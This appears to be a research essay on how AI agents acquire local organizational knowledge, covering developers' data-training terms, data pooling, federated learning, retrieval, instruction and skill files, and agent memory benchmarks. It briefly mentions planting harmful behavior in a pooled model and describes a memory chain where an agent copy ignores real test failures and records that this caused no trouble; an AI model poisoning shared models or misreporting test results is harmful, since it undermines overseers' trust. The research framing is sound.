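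Developers can also buy work made specifically for training. Data suppliers pay former investment-bank analysts to build financial models like those they built at their banks. This captures the skill of the occupation, but an analyst who has left a bank gradually forgets its particular habits, and the bank keeps changing after she leaves. The full archive of a company that has closed would contain much more, including years of messages and tickets and the consequences of many decisions. Its local facts would be nearly useless because the clients and systems they describe are gone, but a model could use the archive to practice working out how a firm operates from its records, which would help it at the next firm.

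Other suppliers place their own engineers with customers to learn their processes and build tools around them. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, made a practice of this, and AI developers including OpenAI now do the same. Scale AI describes a related project in due diligence, the checks that a buyer makes before acquiring a company. The project is meant to capture experts' judgment during real assignments and turn it into playbooks that analysts' AI tools can use, but Scale AI has given no measurements of how well this works.

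Placed engineers are expensive, and much of what they learn serves only one customer, so Patel's objection about cost applies to them in full. But unlike a recording, they can ask questions. An engineer who had read two years of the insurer's release logs would notice the empty weeks at the end of each quarter, and somebody on the team could probably tell her the reason.

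## Will organizations let their data be pooled?

A supplier's engineer working at the insurer can ask the team about its weeks without releases, because the insurer has given her access. Pooled retraining also needs the insurer's permission to put what she or an AI copy learns there into a model that the insurer's rivals use. Developers' current terms often give them that permission for data from individuals and small teams, but seldom for data from large organizations.

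### What developers may train on today

Under terms updated in January 2026, OpenAI does not train on data from the business versions of ChatGPT or from its API (the interface other software uses to access its models) unless the customer opts in. A model customized for one customer stays with that customer. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as archived by the site ConductAtlas in May 2026, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". The company says it would do so only with explicit permission.

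Personal accounts work differently. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people on Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic may train on their conversations, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years. Those who refuse still contribute when they send feedback on an answer or when a safety check flags a conversation, according to ConductAtlas.

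Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on the sessions of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opt out. It may collect the suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names, and how they move through a project. It excludes Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans and all enterprise-owned repositories. GitHub had earlier trained on sessions from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and says that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

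An employee who uses a personal plan at work could therefore give away her employer's code without anyone deciding to. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they have switched off training and obtained written approval.

Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira and the internal document tool Confluence, pools records of office work. Its *Data practices built for responsible AI* describes terms that took effect on August 17, 2026. By default, Atlassian may use the text of tasks and pages from customers on its two cheaper plans but not from those on the two more expensive ones. Any customer can change this setting. Atlassian also collects metadata, such as how complex a page is and which phrases many customers use, and only customers on the most expensive plan can opt out of that.

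Atlassian removes names and email addresses from customer data and combines the data before using it. When it extracts common phrases, it also drops rare ones that may be unique to one organization. This protects customers but removes much of the local knowledge. The filter would keep "vacation policy" but would probably drop any mention of the insurer's habit of not releasing software at the end of a quarter.

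### Zero retention

Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed each request. This is a stronger barrier to pooled retraining than a promise not to train, because it leaves no logs to train on later.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. The rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, and that it would not train on the data.

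Many customers objected anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia kept Fable away from sensitive work and that a large US utility canceled a planned test. The drug maker Novo Nordisk let staff use Claude but not with proprietary data, and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman ran open models on servers cut off from outside networks. These examples come from companies that complained, so they are weak evidence of how common such worries are. But firms that hesitate to let a developer store their data for a month are unlikely to let it train on that data.

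In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that monitors for misuse without keeping customers' content. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that within weeks, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that stores monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. "Drops" overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page that lists models up to November 2026, still sets 30 days as the default for the top models and offers zero retention to eligible customers as a temporary arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

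### Why a firm might refuse or agree

Removing names from business records protects the people in them but can still expose the organization's know-how. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. Even without names and serial numbers, the vendor's system can learn from them which repairs worked, which failures the manufacturer takes seriously, and how it recognizes early signs of serious trouble. This knowledge may be a trade secret and the manufacturer's main advantage over its rivals. Brown also cites a proposed sale of Spirit Airlines' de-identified business records, including years of internal messages, reportedly to Google for $10 million.

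Client confidentiality is another obstacle. The insurer's files contain its clients' contracts and medical details, so the insurer may have no right to share them even if it wants to.

Firms also dislike helping competitors. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, announced that it would combine customers' business contact details to improve everyone's records, and that it would include every account that didn't opt out. It withdrew the plan within days. TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, an opinion piece by the head of a data company, attributes customers' anger more to unfairness than to privacy, because they had spent years cleaning up their lists and the plan would have passed the benefit to their rivals.

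The same article describes pools that lasted. In the 1990s, catalog retailers combined their sales histories so that each could find new buyers. Retailers never saw a rival's customer file, and any retailer that stopped contributing no longer received anything from the pool. Banks pool data to detect card fraud in a similar way.

The AI developers' pools described above have no such rule and give the same improved model to firms that contribute and firms that refuse. One more firm's data also hardly improves a pool that already has thousands of firms. The insurer would get nearly the same product whether or not it shared, so even a small risk is a reason to refuse.

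In an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel predicts that developers will change this bargain once models learn mainly from use. Developers may subsidize customers who allow training on their sessions, especially when the work is hard and valuable, much as Google gives away search. They may also withhold their best models from firms that refuse. Patel expects businesses to resist, partly because they fear depending on one supplier.

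Anthropic's retention rule was a mild trial of the second tactic, because customers could use the best models only if they accepted the company's terms for handling their data. Large customers pushed back and won concessions, which suggests that they can resist such conditions while they have other suppliers. Smaller customers have less leverage. Atlassian's terms already come close to charging for privacy, since only buyers of the top plan can withhold all their data.

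### When rivals share what they learn

Whether competitors gain from a common pool depends on the market they sell in. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies two identical firms that buy machines, such as robots, in each of two periods. The more data machines produce in the first period, the more each machine makes in the second. Without sharing, a firm that starts with K machines learns only from those, and each of its machines makes η(K) units in the second period. With sharing, both firms learn from all 2K machines, and each machine makes η(2K).

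If the price of the product is fixed, sharing makes the two firms better off. They still buy too few machines at the start, because neither counts the benefit its data bring to the other.

The result can reverse when they sell to the same customers. Suppose the price is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, and neither firm buys more machines in the second period. Sharing then pays if and only if

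b < a / (2K[η(K) + η(2K)])

If a = 12 and each firm has one machine that makes 1 unit without sharing and 1.5 units with it, the threshold for b is 12 / (2 × 2.5) = 2.4. When b is 1, each firm earns 10 without sharing and 13.5 with it. When b is 2.5, each earns 7 without sharing and 6.75 with it, because the extra output lowers the price so much. In general, sharing raises firms' earnings when the lower price increases sales enough to raise the industry's revenue. Tong and Manea conclude that necessities are among the products for which compulsory sharing is least likely to help.

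Insurance may not be such a product, even though drivers will not buy twice as many policies just because they are cheap. Firms in the model always sell everything they can make, whereas an insurer could use better software to handle the same claims with fewer staff.

Two other assumptions limit what the model implies for AI copies. The firms are identical, so a lesson learned at one is worth as much at the other, and the model contains no local knowledge. The pool also forms only if both firms agree, and either can deny its rival the benefit by refusing. An AI developer's pool would go ahead without the insurer, so fear of helping competitors is a weaker reason to refuse, except for a firm whose records are unusually good.

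The supplier of the machines is passive in the model. Tong and Manea suggest adding an active supplier that sells its first units cheaply to gather data and charges more later. This pricing resembles Patel's subsidy.

### Will people keep producing knowledge to pool?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study how AI advice affects people's reasons to learn. In their model, doing a task well requires estimating both something general that is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works, and something specific to the case, such as a patient's symptoms. The second estimate is worthless without the first. General knowledge goes out of date because the quantity people are estimating drifts over time.

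A person's effort produces information about her own case, which benefits her, and general information, which goes into a common stock for people who come later. A software engineer who diagnoses a rare bug, for example, gets her own system running again but gains little from explaining the cause to strangers. If an AI agent gives her good advice about her case, she has less reason to make the effort, and she adds less to the common stock. As that stock shrinks, effort becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

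Whether general knowledge disappears depends on how sharply people reduce their effort. In the model, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e<sup>α</sup>/α, where α is greater than 1, and a lower α makes effort respond more strongly to its benefits. An economy with very little general knowledge moves toward having none if α is below 1.25 and gains knowledge if α is above 1.25. When effort is responsive enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge collapses from any starting level. Better sharing of general knowledge always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely.

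The result favors pooling, but the model describes local knowledge poorly. It assumes that each person's circumstances change completely from one period to the next, so nobody builds up experience of a particular place, whereas the insurer's odd rounding of premiums has lasted for years. In the basic version, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in extensions and find that the same forces still operate if AI's contribution is not too strong.

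Kallel and El Louadi (*The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, 2026) reply that collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the model's creators did not measure. They also question the model's fixed division between general and specific knowledge and its assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. They point out that people have raised similar alarms before, and they doubt that governments could adopt the proposed remedy of deliberately making AI advice less accurate.

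Among other evidence, Kallel and El Louadi consider Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. They note that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and internal wikis instead. If so, the knowledge still exists, but data terms now largely determine who can learn from it, because an answer in a business account normally stays with that business.

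### Training without moving the data

Federated learning is a way to train a shared model without collecting the underlying records. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2016, and the company has used it to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards. With firms in place of phones, one round would go as follows:

1. The developer sends the current model, or an adapter for it, to each participating firm.
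2. Each firm trains it for a while on its own records, on computers it controls.
3. Each firm sends back only its update, meaning the changes to the weights.
4. The developer averages the updates, usually giving more weight to firms with more examples, and applies the average to the shared model.
5. It sends out the new version, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight in the shared model starts at 0.50. Training on the insurer's 300 examples raises it to 0.58, and training on a hospital's 100 examples lowers it to 0.46. The new shared value is the average weighted by number of examples, (300 × 0.58 + 100 × 0.46) / 400 = 0.55, which matches neither organization's value. Federated learning changes where training happens, but it has the same difficulty with differences between firms as any other pooled training.

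The contracts and messages never leave the firm, which removes one large target for thieves and may satisfy some confidentiality rules. But the model updates it shares are computed from those records and can reveal them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from such updates, though only for small batches of data.

Firms can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. In a simple version, two firms agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The developer can't recover either update from what it receives, but the sum is correct. Differential privacy limits how much any one firm can change the model and adds random noise to the result. Like Atlassian's filter, differential privacy tends to remove what the model could learn from only one firm. Hiding the data also makes it harder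 to catch a participant who plants a harmful behavior in the shared model, a risk Patel raises for any system that merges what it learns from many users.

None of these methods deals with the fear of helping competitors. If federated learning works, the repair methods of Brown's manufacturer will improve the model that its rivals use. Ten rival drug companies nevertheless agreed to such a scheme in the MELLODDY project, which ended in 2022. They trained a shared model to predict how molecules behave. Each company kept its data and the final layers of its version of the model private, and the combined training improved predictions modestly.

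Work on federated training of large language models has been mostly experimental. OpenFedLLM (2024) used the method to train Meta's Llama 2 on data divided among simulated participants. On a test of financial language, the federated versions beat OpenAI's GPT-4, while a model trained on one participant's data alone did not. The participants held portions of public datasets, so the experiment did not test whether real firms would join or how their habits would conflict.

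The developer of a closed model has another reason to hesitate, because the first step would put the model's weights on customers' computers. The new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic keep customers' data from the developer during safety monitoring, but they don't cover training.

### What stays outside the pool

Under today's terms, AI developers don't train shared models on data from a large organization's business accounts unless the organization opts in. That data includes its private records and the corrections its staff make to an AI's drafts, which may be the only trace of know-how that nobody has written down. Even if every firm opted in, pooling would help little with facts that change from day to day.

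Existing pools draw their data mainly from individuals, small firms and software companies' own employees. These sessions contain many local habits but little evidence of how a company with a compliance department reaches a decision. A pool best prepares a model for a new insurer when it includes data from many other insurers, and under these terms it would include data from few large ones.

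## How far do retrieval and written instructions close the gap?

An insurer that won't let a developer train a model on its records can still let a copy of the model read them while it works. How much this helps depends on whether the copy gets the right records and how well it uses them.

### One request, from index to answer

Suppose the insurer decides to give a full refund to anyone who cancels a policy within 30 days, where it used to refund only the unused part of the premium. An engineer asks the copy to make this change in the old billing system. A typical retrieval system would handle the request like this:

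1. Indexing: before anyone asks for anything, software splits the insurer's wiki pages, tickets, contracts and code into passages of a few hundred words. It stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Search: the system turns the request into a query, such as "refund cancellation 30 days", and collects perhaps fifty passages that share its words or have the closest embeddings.
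3. Selection: a ranking model scores the fifty passages against the request and keeps the best ten.
4. Insertion: the software places those ten in the context window next to the request, ideally with their dates and sources.
5. Answer: the copy reads them and changes the code.

If all goes well, the copy gets the refund policy, the code that calculates refunds, and the old contract that explains why the system rounds some premiums the wrong way. It needs the contract because a full refund should match what the client paid, which differs slightly from what correct rounding would give.

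The search can't find the reason for the rounding if only the colleague on leave remembers it. It still returns the ten nearest passages, however far away they are, so the copy gets no sign that the reason is missing.

A stale page is harder to spot, because a wiki page about a refund rule the insurer dropped two years ago still matches the query perfectly. Preferring recent documents helps only sometimes, since a ten-year-old contract may still bind the insurer while last month's draft policy never took effect. Two current documents can also conflict. If the wiki mentions a cancellation fee and the standard customer letter says there is none, an experienced employee would ask compliance, but the copy may just pick one.

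Retrieval can also fail because of vocabulary. Insurers often call a refund a "return premium", and the programmers who wrote the billing system may have shortened that to "RPADJ". Embeddings work well for ordinary synonyms but badly for private abbreviations, which appear in no public text. An agent that can search repeatedly can get around this by reading the code, noticing the abbreviation and searching again.

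Finally, the contract may be in a legal folder that the engineer isn't allowed to open. A well-built system also hides it from a copy working on her behalf, so the copy sees the same thing it would see if no contract existed.

These failures compound when a task needs several documents. If the refund change depends on three passages and the system independently finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all three only about 73% of the time.

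Letta's *Context-Bench* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well agents search. It scores them on finding and reasoning about information in data files, and the best models of February 2026 reached 83%. The score combines both skills, so it doesn't show how many errors came from search.

### Loading everything instead of searching

With a large enough context window, the insurer could skip the search and load every document. This would solve the vocabulary problem, because "RPADJ" would be in the copy's context whether or not anyone searched for it. It would not help with documents that are missing, stale, conflicting or forbidden.

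Size is the obvious limit. If the insurer has 40,000 documents averaging 1,000 tokens, they total 40 million tokens, forty times a million-token window. The billing system's own code and documentation might total 200,000 tokens, which would fit, but somebody has to decide that the contracts folder matters and the marketing folder doesn't, which is also a form of search.

Accuracy also drops before the context window is full, as Osmani noted, an effect researchers call context rot. In *Knowledge Activation*, Gal Bakal of Yahoo argues that missing local knowledge makes context rot worse. The agent breaks a rule it doesn't know, the user corrects it, it breaks another, and the window fills with failed attempts and corrections. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) cites 2024 work by Nelson Liu and colleagues showing that models often make poor use of material in the middle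 of a long prompt. Newer models are probably better at this.

Models also struggle with short contexts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the last of the five steps by giving models all the information they needed. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone delivery service. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. The one model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks that required working out rules from data or simulating a system.

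The scoring makes these numbers look worse than they are. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion independently with probability p, it would solve a typical task with probability p<sup>16.6</sup>, so a solving rate of 23.7% would imply a p of about 0.92. Failures probably cluster, so the true figure may be lower. Still, the models seem to have got most details right but usually missed at least one, and a refund change that meets fifteen of seventeen requirements can still send people the wrong amount of money.

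Dou and colleagues report that models often failed because they ignored what the context contained. Some contexts deliberately contradict common knowledge, as the insurer's odd rounding does. A follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), traced 95.5% of the requirements it checked to the material the model was given, and 71.6% were stated outright. Yet twelve methods for helping models use a context did little better than giving them the whole text.

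GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and 2026 models have improved so much on other tests that they probably do better on this one too.

### Instruction files

Programmers can give an agent local knowledge more simply by writing a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. It might explain how to run the tests, how the project names things and which folders to leave alone. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active public projects had such a file in October 2026.

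Tests of whether these files help seem to disagree. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 124 small changes that ten projects had already merged. The researchers restored each project to its state before the change and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex redo the change with and without the file. With the file, the median run time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 28.6%. The median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 16.6%, but the total number it processed barely changed, because most of the total is text the agent reads. The researchers did not score whether the changes were correct, and only checked a sample of 50 to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

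Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did score correctness. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects without instruction files, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could be due to chance. Some later work, including *Knowledge Activation*, cites this study as showing that instruction files reduce success, a stronger claim than Gloaguen and colleagues now make. Agents with a file cost about 20% more to run because they ran more tests, searched more files and reasoned for longer.

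| Study | Agents | Tasks | Effect on success | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 1 | 124 | not scored | median time down 29%, tokens written down 17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 4 | 438 | −2% to +2.4%, within chance | cost up about 20% |
| Khatri | 2 | 17 | within chance | mostly unchanged |

The success results are easy to reconcile, since an agent can reach the same answer sooner. The effort results conflict more directly. Khatri suggests that the two groups may have used different agents that find different tasks difficult. But Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, and their agent reasoned for longer when it had the file.

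The contents of the files look like a better explanation. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Anthropic's agent Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23% faster with it. In another project, which had little to warn about, runs took 82 seconds longer with the file. These comparisons involve a handful of tasks, and neither is statistically solid. But they are plausible, because a warning about a slow test suite means the agent doesn't have to run it to find out, while a page of general advice gives the agent more to do. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise found that project overviews, which most model-written files contain, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

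Khatri's result on success is weak evidence by itself, because his design had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect. His inspection of the failures is more informative. He looked at attempts that had failed just a few tests and concluded that none would have succeeded with one more fact about the project. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent instead retried after a failure. Khatri attributes this to a lack of programming skill, but the cause could equally be a local preference that nobody had put in the file.

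### Passing tests and following rules

All of these results count code as successful if it passes tests, but METR's maintainers rejected many patches that passed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which code that passed every test broke the project's conventions.

Agents follow specific instructions. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used the project's own tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when it didn't. General training wouldn't teach a model to use a tool that exists in only one project, so here the file clearly supplied local knowledge.

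The test tasks also came with detailed descriptions, which left little for the files to add. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write the descriptions for the 138 new tasks using the finished changes, and Lulla and colleagues did something similar. An engineer at the insurer would more likely type "make refunds full within 30 days" and expect the copy to have the remaining details.

*Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) directly measured how well coding agents follow a team's recorded product decisions. An agent that could consult those decisions had a compliance rate 49 percentage points higher than an agent that had only the code. The experiment covered only eight tasks, all in one project. The better-informed agent also had a written plan and could ask for guidance midway, so the improvement can't be attributed to the recorded decisions alone.

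### Skill files

An instruction file is always in the context window, so it has to stay short. A skill file holds the procedure for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates, and the agent opens it only when it seems relevant. The insurer might have one for changes that affect what customers pay.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and agent program. Files prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Some tasks improved far more. On one about detecting intruders in a computer network, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

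The average overstates how much an ordinary skill file would help, because the benchmark's maintainers removed candidate tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference. Even so, the files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 remaining tasks, usually because they prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked.

Agents that had to write their own skill files before starting did worse than they did with no files. Scores fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Files written by people had raised the same three agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. Li and colleagues found that the agents sometimes never opened the files they had written, sometimes spent effort on them that the task needed, and sometimes wrote confident nonsense. An agent that writes down only what it already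 knows adds no new information, but notes from its own work at the insurer could do better, since they would contain things it had learned there.

More text did not help either. Tasks with one to three skill files gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Standard-length files added 21.5 points, and comprehensive documentation added 0.7. The insurer would gain a good deal from a page on how refunds differ from other payments, but almost nothing from pasting in its 200-page billing manual.

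Newer models still benefit from skill files. On the November 2026 board in Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads with 69.8% when it has the files, at nine cents a task, so it still fails about three tasks in ten with a suitable procedure in the folder. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 61.6% at $4.52 a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54.1%. The board has no score for GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI shows the gain from skill files for only ten of its 36 entries. Those gains range from 17.6 to 25.4 points and may well be the ten largest. The gains also vary between runs. With the same agent program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 21.2 points in this run and 13.6 in the one by Li and colleagues.

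These files mostly contain field expertise, much of it from public sources, so the benchmark is stronger evidence for written procedures in general than for local ones. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6), which Li and colleagues attribute to how much of each field models have already seen in training. Models have seen none of the insurer's internal procedures, so by that reasoning a good local file should help at least as much, but nobody has tested this on private procedures at any scale.

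These tests also made the agents' job easier by giving them a folder that held only files suited to the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), from researchers at Oxford, proposes a benchmark in which agents must choose files from a whole library and may carry memories of earlier work, as they would in a company. It has no results yet.

The only company-wide account comes from Yahoo, where Bakal's team built 87 skill files from the company's procedures. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. People are poor judges of how much time they save. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

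### Records, news and know-how

Retrieval supplies private records well. If the contract behind the rounding exists and the copy is allowed to read it, an agent that can search several times will probably find it. The harder part is applying what it found. For example, the CL-bench results suggest that search failures alone don't explain C3 AI's poor scores with retrieval.

Retrieval only partly supplies changing facts. An index is only as current as its last update, and the pages in it are older. The copy can query the insurer's live systems directly for things like staff calendars or the list of active clients. But news that travels by conversation never gets into any system, so if the head of compliance changed her mind about the cancellation fee this morning, the copy won't know until somebody tells it.

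Retrieval can't supply unspoken know-how directly, and the nearest substitutes are old cases. A search can find the last five changes to the billing system and the reviewers' comments on them, and the copy can imitate these, though it has to guess what they have in common. Whatever an expert can put into words belongs in a skill file, and the gains in SkillsBench suggest that writing one is worth an afternoon of her time. The file costs much less than the separate training procedures Patel had in mind because it serves every copy in the company. She still has to keep it up to date and check the copy's changes against what she couldn't put into words.

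## Do AI agents improve with sustained work inside one organization?

If an agent learned from its own work at the insurer, each task would prepare it for the next, saving the staff much of the effort of maintaining skill files. To tell whether agents learn this way, researchers have to distinguish the abilities a model gains at the insurer from those it already had.

### Three runs of the same tasks

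The cleanest test runs one model through the same sequence of tasks in one organization three times. The model keeps its memory from task to task in the first run, has it wiped after every task in the second, and in the third has it replaced with memory from an equal number of tasks at a different organization. The gain from experience is the first run's score minus the second's, and the local part of that gain is the first run's score minus the third's.

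Suppose the insurer's agent does 200 tasks, and reviewers accept or reject each result without knowing which run it came from. These are invented acceptance rates:

| Memory | Tasks 1–50 | Tasks 51–100 | Tasks 101–150 | Tasks 151–200 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every task | 44% | 38% | 42% | 36% | 40% |
| From another organization | 45% | 43% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| Kept | 46% | 54% | 64% | 68% | 58% |

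Across all tasks, experience adds 18 points. Experience at another organization would have added 6 of those points, and pooled retraining might too. The other 12 count as local, but this split depends on which outside organization is used for comparison. If an insurer is compared with a hospital, the 12 points include general knowledge of insurance, which another insurer's records could have supplied.

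The insurer could not measure its agent's gain from experience by charting the acceptance rate, because the difficulty of the tasks also changed. The acceptance rate rose by 22 points between the first and last fifty tasks, while the gain from experience grew by 30 points, from 2 to 32. The difference arose because the later tasks were harder, as the falling scores with memory reset show. If the easy tasks had come last, the acceptance rate could have risen without any learning. Researchers address this problem by repeating the sequence in several random orders.

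Two other changes can make a firm's agent appear to improve with experience. The firm will probably switch to a newer model every few months, and if the new model scores ten points higher without any memory, the chart rises by ten points. The engineers also learn which tasks to give the agent and how to phrase them, so even an agent with no memory would seem to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare support workers who had the AI assistant with others who did not yet have it, but a firm with one agent has no comparison group.

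Several published studies have compared agents that keep their memory with agents whose memory is reset, and one has also tried giving agents memory from other settings. None seems to have compared all three cleanly.

### What an agent saves and recalls

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical debugging assistant without memory that has to relearn the layout of a codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday.

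*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark that puts coding tasks in sequence, describes a typical remedy. After each attempt, the system saves a summary of the problem, the solution and its reasoning, the tools the agent used, and whether it succeeded. For each new task, it retrieves the records of the most similar past tasks, favoring those from the same sequence.

Other systems save complete transcripts or let the model keep a notepad that it rewrites as it works. When a session outgrows the context window, many agent programs have the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that compaction and memory are the same operation, since in both cases a model compresses what it knows for a later copy of itself.

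Each step can introduce errors. Suppose a copy runs the insurer's refund tests while a server is down and notes that the tests are unreliable. The next copy reads the note, ignores a real failure, and records that ignoring the tests caused no trouble. Details also get lost when notes are summarized. If each rewrite keeps a given detail 98% of the time, the detail has about a 36% chance of surviving fifty rewrites. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) lists similar problems in memories written as ordinary text, which go stale, repeat or contradict themselves, and become hard to check as they grow.

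Notes that used to be true may do more damage than notes that were always false. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an agent that kept all its knowledge in a folder while playing games whose rules it had to discover. The record of play eventually corrected false beliefs. The most damaging failure, which appeared in three runs of one game, came from a belief that was true of one task but false of the next. The insurer's old refund rule is this kind of belief, because everything the insurer's agent saw before the change confirmed it.

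Agents may also fail to use their memory. In five runs described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents with a working memory tool and 32 mentions of it in their instructions wrote at most one note. In another run, the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, although the store already held four relevant notes. When software put the notes directly into the context window, one agent began to maintain them and deleted a warning that its work had made obsolete. The experiment shows how to get agents to use memory, but because all 12 graded runs passed their tests, it doesn't show whether memory makes agents succeed more often.

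### Memory kept against memory reset

Memory is most clearly useful when the agent lacks a single fact. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small project with two interchangeable login modules, of which the team had approved one. Nothing in the code showed which. Agents without memory called the choice a tie, guessed, and were wrong every time, while agents with a note of the decision from an earlier session were right every time. The results were the same for a frontier model and Anthropic's smaller Haiku model, because neither could work out the team's decision from the code. The experiment was very small, with five repetitions, and the note contained the exact answer the agent needed.

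*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents perform when their memory is kept and when it is reset, on six harder kinds of work, including changing a codebase, forecasting sales, playing poker, and working out which radio channels are in use. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

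They measure learning as the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves:

gain = (score with memory kept − score with memory reset) / (maximum score − score with memory reset)

An agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4%.

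One of the systems they tested, ACE, rewrites an agent's instructions after every task. It comes from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes ACE's cycle as generation, reflection and curation. The agent attempts a task, a further step draws lessons from the attempt, and another step edits a playbook for the agent to read next time. Five ways of giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a memory produced these results:

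| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% (±9.1) | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ten | 20.2% (±5.9) | $18.30 |
| Codex, which summarizes long conversations | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% (±2.5) | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model updates itself | 7.8% (±3.0) | $14.30 |

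Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, the full history did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost.

Even the best system hardly improved on the codebase, poker or a set of medical studies, though it gained early in sales forecasting and steadily on the radio task. The codebase result matters most for the insurer. The agent may have improved so little there because it can reread the code each time and gains little from remembering it. Across the benchmark, agents tended to hold on to early mistakes even after learning that their answers were wrong.

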